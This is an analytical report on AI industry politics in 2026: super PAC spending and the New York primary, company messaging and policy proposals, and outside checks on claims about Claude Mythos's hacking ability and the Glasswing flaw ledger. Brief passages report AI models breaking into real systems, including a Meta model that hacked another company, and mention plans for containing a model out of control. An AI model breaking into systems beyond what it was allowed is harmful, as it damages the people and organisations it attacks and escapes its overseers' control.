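Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million and were expected to double it. Other backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, and Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future.

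The Leading the Future network wanted light regulation under national rules that would override state laws. It supported Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. In April 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). White's tracker lists $75.1 million raised by the network's PACs. The higher figure also covers affiliated groups and may include pledges that donors had not yet paid.

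Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, and it also has a super PAC for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 and $20 million more in July. The nonprofit wants AI companies to be more open about risks and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. When it made the first gift, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that such policies would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself.

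In its July announcement, Anthropic said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", a condition that its February announcement had not mentioned and that news reports often left out. Anthropic's $40 million therefore did not pay for Public First's election ads, though it could have helped indirectly by letting the group spend more of its other donations on elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC without such a condition (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

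Meta set up its own super PACs for state races. In August and September 2025 it announced one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million supporting state politicians friendly to AI. Counts of spending on Congress exclude this money, so they understate what AI companies spent on politics.

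Several newer groups were active by the autumn. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together, a safety group that attacked Republicans over AI, announced $4 million in spending. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, which focused on AI regulation. On the right, the Alliance for a Better Future supported Republican Senate candidates, in one case with an ad warning that left-wing Democrats would regulate AI for their own benefit.

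### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act, who promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. He had earlier left Palantir, citing ethical concerns, according to Fortune (2026). In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat Jerry Nadler was giving up after more than thirty years. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would in effect choose its next representative. Bores was an easier target than a sitting member of Congress because he lacked an incumbent's advantages.

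By mid-February Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 in his support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future eventually spent about $8.2 million in total, and Public First spent much more. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) puts Public First's total at about $15 million, while NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts it at roughly $13 million. With Larsen's super PAC included, spending for Bores came to around $18 million, according to City & State (2026).

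Bores lost on 23 June with 35.0% of the vote. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39.1% in a crowded field that included Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, and George Conway, a lawyer known for opposing Trump. Lasher had worked for Nadler and was his chosen successor. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a data center moratorium. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he rebuffed both companies after his victory.

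Leading the Future spent $8.2 million to defeat its first target, Bores. He lost to Lasher, who also supported strict AI rules. Josh Vlasto, who helped found the group, responded in June by saying only that it would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The best case for the group's strategy is that Bores would have made AI his main subject in Congress, while Lasher might only vote for other people's bills. Lasher weakened that case in October by calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

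Supporters of AI safety rules argued that the attacks had helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such rules, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). This is plausible, but many candidates in crowded primaries start in single digits, and Bores also had more than $13 million in outside advertising supporting him. The attacks brought in much of that money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organizers attributed to anger at the spending against pro-regulation candidates (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

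But Public First also lost the race, after spending much more than its rival. Its money may have made Bores competitive, but Manhattan Democrats who cared about AI safety could vote for Lasher without giving up much on that issue.

There is little sign that the attack scared other legislators away from AI regulation, if that was its purpose. On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate after criticizing AI super PACs. In Congress, members of both parties proposed new powers to shut down dangerous models. Leading the Future later spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored one of those proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act.

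### OpenAI's staff and the donors who left

The Bores campaign also caused trouble inside OpenAI, where some employees saw Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, though he said he had donated in a personal capacity. In June OpenAI said publicly that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and that he had no plans to give more. His second $25 million had been due in the first quarter of the year. The public learned of his decision only on 30 September, when *The New York Times* reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

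In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC opposing the one that Brockman, their company's president, had funded. The sum was much smaller than Brockman's $25 million, but AI companies compete hard for researchers, who can easily move to a rival, so executives have reason to care what they think. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, does not depend on the same people, which may be why it kept giving after Brockman had stopped.

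Other supporters then distanced themselves. In September about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject money from Leading the Future (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In October Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted donating to the group. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had good reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, so his remark is weak evidence of how voters responded to the money. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

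### Safe seats in the autumn

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. Five days before the November election, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog said broke federal disclosure rules.

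Sledge's sources thought the companies had discovered how much the public disliked them. That is probably part of the explanation, but supporting safe winners was always part of the Fairshake method, so doing it in October doesn't by itself show a retreat. The unspent money is better evidence of one. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) said the biggest spending might still be ahead, yet Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. A super PAC that thought its ads could win close races would have had plenty of places to spend that money, since the party that controls Congress decides which AI bills get a vote.

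### What the money won and lost

Leading the Future spent heavily in only one competitive general election race, the South Carolina Senate race, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a lower total of nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff, but it was published the morning after the election and may have missed some late spending.

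White lists AI and cryptocurrency money separately for each race, so AI money can be examined alone. The table covers the contests on her list that had AI money and a declared winner, and includes what groups spent in the primaries for the same seats.

| Race | AI-related money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Lost |
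| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout, from the Guardrails Alliance | Won |
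| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), partly from the Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel (D) or against his opponent, from Public First and You Can Push Back | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Won |

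About $8 million of this money went to the losing side and about $2.5 million to the winning side. More than half of the losing money went to a single race in South Carolina, which accounts for much of the imbalance. The groups in the table were also on different sides. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent $960,000 on a Republican who lost. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side lost.

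These sums are small compared with most headline totals because those totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had *given* more than $180 million to political groups by September. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, shows that AI super PACs had *spent* $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across both networks, including the primaries. *WIRED* estimated that Leading the Future spent about $10 million of that $79 million on the general election.

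The $250 million in White's headline combines AI and cryptocurrency money, and about $170 million of it, or two-thirds, came from cryptocurrency. White also found that the two industries had $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. Most of that was cryptocurrency money too, because more than $64 million of it went to the Ohio Senate race, which returned Sherrod Brown to the Senate. Brown had campaigned against data centers, but the money against him came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, so his victory was not a defeat for AI money.

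### Win rates that safe seats inflate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said its side had won 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or about 92%. White checked this against race ratings and found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If it had lost all 18, it could still have claimed a success rate of 80%. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

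Leading the Future also spent mostly in safe seats, so its win rate could be inflated in the same way. A win rate counts a $50,000 ad for a certain winner the same as an $8 million attack in a close primary. White's *Election results*, which covers both industries, reports that the money achieved its aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that 28% of the dollars were spent on the losing side.

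Even a count weighted by dollars records who won and leaves out the winner's views. It would count the New York primary as a clear success for Leading the Future and a clear failure for Public First, although the winner had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target.

### Whether the money backfired

*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, argued that technology companies and their executives had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and largely lost. The losses don't show that the money backfired, though, because the candidates it supported might have done no better without it.

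Republicans did very badly in the 2026 election, losing Senate races even in Kansas and Texas. Most of the AI money spent on losing candidates in competitive general elections supported Republicans, who would have lost whether voters resented the money, ignored it or were slightly persuaded by it. The $81,000 spent in Kansas could hardly have changed a statewide result in either direction. Republicans backed by groups that wanted strict AI rules also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than positions on AI.

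Other rich donors also lost. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Musk's candidate for the Senate in Texas was defeated, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Musk owns an AI company, but Ramaswamy's and Jackson's defeats had nothing to do with AI super PACs. The wealthy appeared to be winning in California, where a proposed wealth tax was trailing the day after the election.

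To find out whether AI money hurt candidates, researchers would have to compare recipients with similar candidates in similar districts who received none. They would also have to account for super PACs often sending late money to candidates who are already in trouble. South Carolina is the most likely case of harm, because Andrews turned the issue into a nickname for Graham. But she attacked him over data centers, which were unpopular regardless of who paid for his ads.

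There is better evidence that the money drew attention to AI, a subject Leading the Future would have preferred to avoid. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The network's ads could avoid mentioning AI, as its Gober ads did, but news coverage of the New York race was largely about AI companies trying to choose a member of Congress. The companies' own staff also saw that coverage, and Brockman complained of the distraction before the general election campaign began. Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup around a more partisan plan for 2028.

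## Advertising, policy offers and a change of tone, 2026

While Leading the Future tried to elect friendlier politicians, the AI companies tried to change voters' opinions of AI. They hired marketing chiefs, bought advertising and a talk show, published plans for taxing firms like themselves, and became more careful about forecasting mass unemployment. Each company's approach depended a good deal on why its leaders thought people were angry.

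### How the industry explained the anger

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta blamed his competitors. In an essay published in August 2026, he called it surprising that the talk from many AI developers was "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, reads this as a jab at Dario Amodei of Anthropic. David Stout (2026), who founded a smaller AI company, argues in *The billion-dollar justification* that the big labs need people to fear for their jobs.

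The timing gives this explanation some support. Public concern jumped in 2023, when company heads signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and young adults became much more pessimistic about jobs between 2024 and 2026, when executives forecast layoffs. But people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned about AI, even though they could hear the same forecasts. The most effective opposition also came from concerns about farmland, electricity bills and teenagers confiding in chatbots, which had little to do with the executives' warnings.

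Others blamed AI safety advocates. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A broader version of the accusation includes safety groups, or foreign rivals that would gain if America slowed down. The safety groups are well funded, but concern in Pew's surveys had reached its 2026 level two years before Public First existed. Foreign governments may well spread hostile posts about AI, but that wouldn't explain local opposition such as the petition in Wilmington, Ohio.

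Pew's surveys do not show that people who have heard more about AI like it more. This is evidence against the explanation that the backlash arose because companies never made AI's benefits clear. Senate Republicans took roughly that view in their Ohio memo, and it appeals to executives because the remedy is better communication rather than a different product.

Branch, the Public Citizen advocate, thinks people understood the companies' plans well enough and disliked them. He thinks the companies are treating an accountability problem as a public relations problem. His explanation fits the local votes best, since residents were rejecting specific buildings on specific land. "Understood" is a bit generous, given how many people believe exaggerated claims about water, but those people can still be right that a data center will be noisy and employ few people.

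In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei described hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI, a diagnosis closer to Branch's than to Zuckerberg's. If he is right, paying the neighbours' electricity bills will do little to reduce that hostility, and the companies need an answer to the fear of losing work.

### The case for warning people

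If executives believe that AI could destroy millions of jobs or help someone build a biological weapon, keeping quiet to protect their image would be worse than frightening people. Cigarette makers did their greatest harm by hiding what they knew. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar defence in May 2026. He said critics had told him he could have spared the world a lot of gloom, and he replied that he had seen a real risk, thought people should talk about it, and still thought it might happen (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Amodei wrote that he had warned about jobs to give governments and companies time to prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom".

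The defence works best when the person giving the warning also asks for rules they would have to obey. The 2023 extinction statement was weak by that standard because it contained no such request. Amodei's June essay was stronger because he asked for the government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Two days after he published it, the Commerce Department used a different power to take two Anthropic models offline.

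Warnings can also help to sell a product, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is motivated by concern or sales. Critics of warnings can change their tone too, as Jensen Huang of Nvidia did. In mid-2025 he publicly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. By November Nvidia had invested about $10 billion in the company, and in January 2026 he called its Claude model "incredible", according to Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight*.

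### Softer forecasts about jobs

The change of tone was mostly about jobs, and it came in the spring of 2026.

| Executive | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Many jobs would go away, though people would find new things to do | He had been "pretty wrong" about the economic effects and was "delighted" about it (May) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Automating 90% of a job lets people do far more of the other 10% (May); lasting job losses remain a "decent possibility" (June) |

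Rogelberg describes both men as admitting they had been wrong, which is fair to Altman, who said so himself, but not to Amodei. Amodei's argument about the 90% depends on how much more work customers want. If AI does nine-tenths of a job, one person can do the work of ten, so everyone keeps working only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy four times as much, which would be an extraordinary boom, six in ten of those jobs still disappear.

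Anthropic as a whole had hardly retreated. In the same week as Altman's remarks, Chris Olah, another of its co-founders, told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Altman had been among those talking about a jobs apocalypse a year earlier. He now said he did not expect the kind that "some of the companies in our space" talk about, as quoted in *Tech Giant CEOs Retreat From AI Jobs Apocalypse Predictions Amid Revenue Push*.

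Altman had a good reason to change his mind, since economists had found little sign of AI in national employment figures. He also said he had let AI handle his email and Slack messages, then gone back to answering them himself because people care about dealing with other people. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion each. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) links the softer tone to those plans and to growing hostility from consumers, and adds that investors such as Marc Andreessen were saying similar things. Private investors may like hearing that a product replaces workers, but a company that needs the goodwill of millions of small shareholders and their elected representatives has reason to describe it differently.

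### OpenAI buys a talk show

In January 2026 the companies began hiring people to manage their reputations. Microsoft's AI division recruited Andréa Mallard from Pinterest to run its marketing, and Nvidia hired Alison Wagonfeld from Google Cloud as its first marketing chief.

OpenAI bought TBPN, a three-hour live talk show about technology and business, on 2 April. The entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays host it every weekday. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the show had 11 employees and about 70,000 viewers per episode, and that its advertising revenue was roughly $5 million in 2025 and on course to pass $30 million in 2026.

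Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff in a message that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" (OpenAI, 2026). She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. She also said its hosts would help with OpenAI's marketing outside the show and report to Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief who had helped found Leading the Future. Altman said he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

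That promise is hard to rely on. OpenAI planned to close the show's advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. The show had been paid by many sponsors, including Google's Gemini, and would now depend on one owner. Its hosts also bang a gong when a start-up raises money, and Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, called the promise "irrelevant" because TBPN had never been adversarial, as quoted in the newsletter Memorandum.

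TBPN could do little to win over the general public. Its audience of 70,000 is about one in 4,000 American adults, and it is popular mainly with people who work in technology or invest in it. The purchase makes more sense as a way to influence investors and recruits, and to hire two people who are good at internet marketing.

### Taxes, dividends and a shorter week

Four days after buying TBPN, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper with 20 proposals. OpenAI argued that governments raise much of their money from wages, so if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of companies, governments will have less to spend just as more people need help. It suggested higher taxes on the capital gains of the wealthy, on corporate income and on lasting profits from AI, and possibly taxes related to automated labour, according to Fortune (2026).

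OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of the growth from AI. Cash payments, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when job disruption passed a set threshold, without waiting for Congress. Health insurance and pensions would follow workers from job to job, and workers would have a formal say in how their employers use AI. Employers would turn some of the productivity gains into better benefits or shorter hours. According to The Decoder, the paper also proposes trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay.

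In the paper, OpenAI also proposed that companies report failures and near misses to the authorities, and that governments prepare plans for containing a model that had got out of control. It called for audits before and after release, but only for a narrow set of highly capable future models, a limit much like the one in the White House commitments of 2023.

Critics thought OpenAI's paper was a substitute for rules. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, describes it as advertising in the form of policy. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* (2026) called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes the best case for the paper, arguing that readers should be wary of the company's self-interest but that elected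 politicians had produced nothing as comprehensive.

OpenAI answered that the proposals were "early and exploratory". Altman called them a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in free use of its models, and opened a workshop in Washington to discuss the ideas. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

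OpenAI was much more specific when it wanted something for itself than it was in the 2026 paper. In March 2025 it had told the White House which state rules it wanted protection from and what it would offer in return. The 2026 paper gave no tax rate, no size for the wealth fund and no dates, although a company can reasonably leave tax rates to Congress. The company was also still lobbying to stop states from passing their own AI laws, TechCentral.ie reported that month. The $25 million that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future, which was their own money, would have paid for 250 of the largest research grants.

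### Anthropic asks for binding rules

Anthropic published more specific proposals on 10 June. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had asked only for transparency in 2025 because the risks were still unclear, and that Claude Mythos Preview had changed this. He now wanted frontier AI to be regulated like aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism.

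The economic plan, in Anthropic (2026), is tied to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would extend investment accounts to all working-age adults, possibly funded with shares in AI companies, and would top up the pay of people who had to take worse jobs.
- At about 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, and people who had used them up or could not find a first job would get monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers.
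- Beyond that, the link between work and income might break. Amodei suggested a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that studies of wage insurance in Canada and Germany were less encouraging than the American evidence, and that investment accounts grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. The limits on replacing workers would also start late. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put about 8.5 million more Americans out of work before Anthropic supported any slowdown. Because 10% is the bottom of the range that Amodei forecast in 2025, the plan is further evidence that he had not dropped his forecast.

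Anthropic said that any firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others, so the rules would have to apply to everyone. This is true, but it also serves Anthropic's interests by justifying not slowing down in the meantime. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment* reported that the company pledged $350 million towards the problem. Fortune (2026) traced $200 million of that to a research fund with few published details.

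Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is plausible, because some investors recommend this strategy. Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, written the same month, told AI companies that donations and attack ads would not be enough to stop regulation, and advised them to propose standards that ideally only their own product could meet. Mandatory testing would cost small developers proportionally more, as licensing would have in 2023. Still, it would be odd for a company to propose, purely as a marketing ploy, a rule that lets the government stop its main product.

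### Four companies, different pitches

The advertising began with the companies attacking each other. In February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking advertisements inside chatbots, which OpenAI was about to introduce. Altman called the commercial "dishonest", and a marketing expert told Fortune (2026) that his reaction showed how well it had worked. An OpenAI employee wrote that he preferred his own company's "positive outlook on AI" to Anthropic's negative one, and Brockman reposted this, according to Fortune (2026). In June OpenAI ran retro-style ads meant to make AI seem more human, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Embraces Retro Ads To Humanize AI Ahead Of IPO* (2026) reports.

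Meta released a 60-second film on 23 July as part of a larger campaign. A week earlier, employees had sued the company, alleging that it had used AI in choosing whom to lay off. The film's voiceover said, "Call us optimists, call us dreamers, call us whatever the hell you want ..." Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* pointed out that the film barely showed any AI. It showed crowds, a dancing couple and Meta's older apps. Mara Einstein, a media scholar, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, that the film did not address the basic question of how AI would affect the viewer. Anthropic's World Cup ad, by contrast, dealt with people's fears directly.

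Zuckerberg made the argument in a 6,500-word essay on 10 August. He argued that the common fears were overblown and that the real danger was one company or government controlling the most powerful AI. He objected to any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month", roughly the length of the review Trump had just ordered, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He also gave Meta's independent board power to approve the safety criteria for new models, and announced a $1 billion fund for towns with Meta data centers. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after the news that a Meta model had hacked another company.

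Each company's message suited its business. Meta gives its apps away and was about to release new open models, so it stood to gain if people worried more about concentrated control of AI than about misuse. Zuckerberg also defended training models on the output of stronger ones, which helps companies that are behind. Critics in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) called his message self-serving. Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, and rules requiring caution would burden it less than its rivals. OpenAI, which has a huge consumer product and investors to satisfy, ran cheerful advertising and proposed generous reforms that were a long way off.

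Google was quieter than the other three. It remains one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, according to TechCentral.ie, and it shows people AI in its search results whether or not they have seen an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic were catching up on lobbying. They spent $2.22 million and $3.53 million respectively on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about double and triple their earlier spending, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams by a member of the Guardrails group, which opposes Leading the Future.

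### Little sign that it worked

The most useful message test was a Blue Rose Research survey in March, before most of the campaigns. Most people distrusted leaders' promises of shared economic gains from AI, and even more distrusted their assurances about jobs. When Altman reassured people about jobs, he was therefore addressing the subject on which they were less likely to believe him. People may find warnings easier to believe, since most already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but they did not necessarily get that idea from Amodei.

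Commentators were too quick to declare the summer advertising a failure. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, relied on a Pew survey published in August, but Pew had done the interviews in June, before Meta's film came out. Later figures are only a little more informative. A CNBC poll reported in August found that most people aged 18 to 34 did not trust nine listed AI leaders to act responsibly, according to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian article *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in the Associated Press poll that autumn as in YouGov's poll at the start of June. Because the two pollsters use different methods, this comparison could hide a small improvement, but not a large one.

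The media analysis firm CARMA reviewed 3,481 articles and found that fear outweighed excitement in news coverage for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, by 38% to 32%, according to *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026). In the same quarter, Meta ran its campaign, Zuckerberg published his essay, and several companies admitted that their models had broken into real systems.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced the year's clearest gain in reputation. After the company refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported in March. The Super Bowl commercial had run only a few weeks earlier and may explain some of the downloads, and people who download a chatbot are not the ones who most dislike AI.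 But Anthropic had put a $200 million contract at risk, and people could see that it meant what it said, whereas the wealth fund, the four-day week and the film about betting on people had not yet cost any company much.

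## Outside checks on what companies claim, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was believable because it hurt the company. AI companies lose nothing by making most of their claims about themselves, and by 2026 fewer people were willing to take their word.

In 2023 outsiders had few ways to check AI companies' claims, and even the later scoring of the White House commitments relied on the companies' own documents. The claims became more important when Anthropic's announcement about one model's hacking ability led to an urgent meeting of Wall Street's chief executives, and when both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell shares to the public. Some companies had also damaged their credibility, as Meta did when its internal chatbot rules became public.

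The people and institutions that now check AI companies' claims differ mostly in what information they can get. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts. Independent evaluators and government institutes mostly test what a company agrees to show them. Journalists depend on leaks, and investors in a private company depend on what its managers tell them. Employees see more than any of these groups, but the company can fire them.

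### How good Mythos was at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means working out an attack that uses a flaw. An attacker needs both skills, but there is much better evidence for the claim about exploiting flaws than for the claim about finding them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack, into one index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The size of each lead is uncertain, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5.

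Epoch AI also explained why some people had thought the two models were about equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos, and several tests were too easy to reveal a difference between the models. The government therefore had a better technical reason than critics assumed for treating Mythos more strictly than GPT-5.5, although this doesn't show that officials acted for that reason.

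The British government's AISI reached a similar conclusion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It called the model a "step up" and found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. A fair test would give an older model the same budget.

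The closest thing to such a test was Mythos's search of curl, a widely used program for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched. Only one of the five flaws it reported was real, and that one was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so a better model might find much more in ordinary software.

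The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't justify that much certainty. His other complaint, that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it, is stronger. In the status report Schneier was discussing, Anthropic had explained that publishing its partners' findings before people had installed fixes would put users at risk. Withholding details until then is normal practice in security, but it means outsiders can't check the most alarming claims while they are in the news.

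### Counting the fixes

In May Anthropic started a public ledger of the flaws its models had found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) pointed out that the ledger marked only 217 as fixed, and called this "a staggering failure".

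The figure of 217 is accurate but misleading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, an article for a German AI site, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which listed 629 flaws that maintainers had patched. The 217 are only those whose ledger entry had the status "fixed". Most of the 37,966 findings were also unconfirmed, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers, who can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The share fixed depends heavily on which numbers one divides:

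| Flaws fixed | As a share of all 37,966 findings | As a share of the 5,087 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 217, by ledger status | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629, by patches released | 1.7% | 12.4% |

VulnCheck also wrote that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. But VulnCheck's own September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gave the dashboard's count of patched flaws as 421. That count rose by 208 in two months, so fixing had not stalled. Maintainers had also had little time to respond to more than half of the reported flaws, which had reached them only since September.

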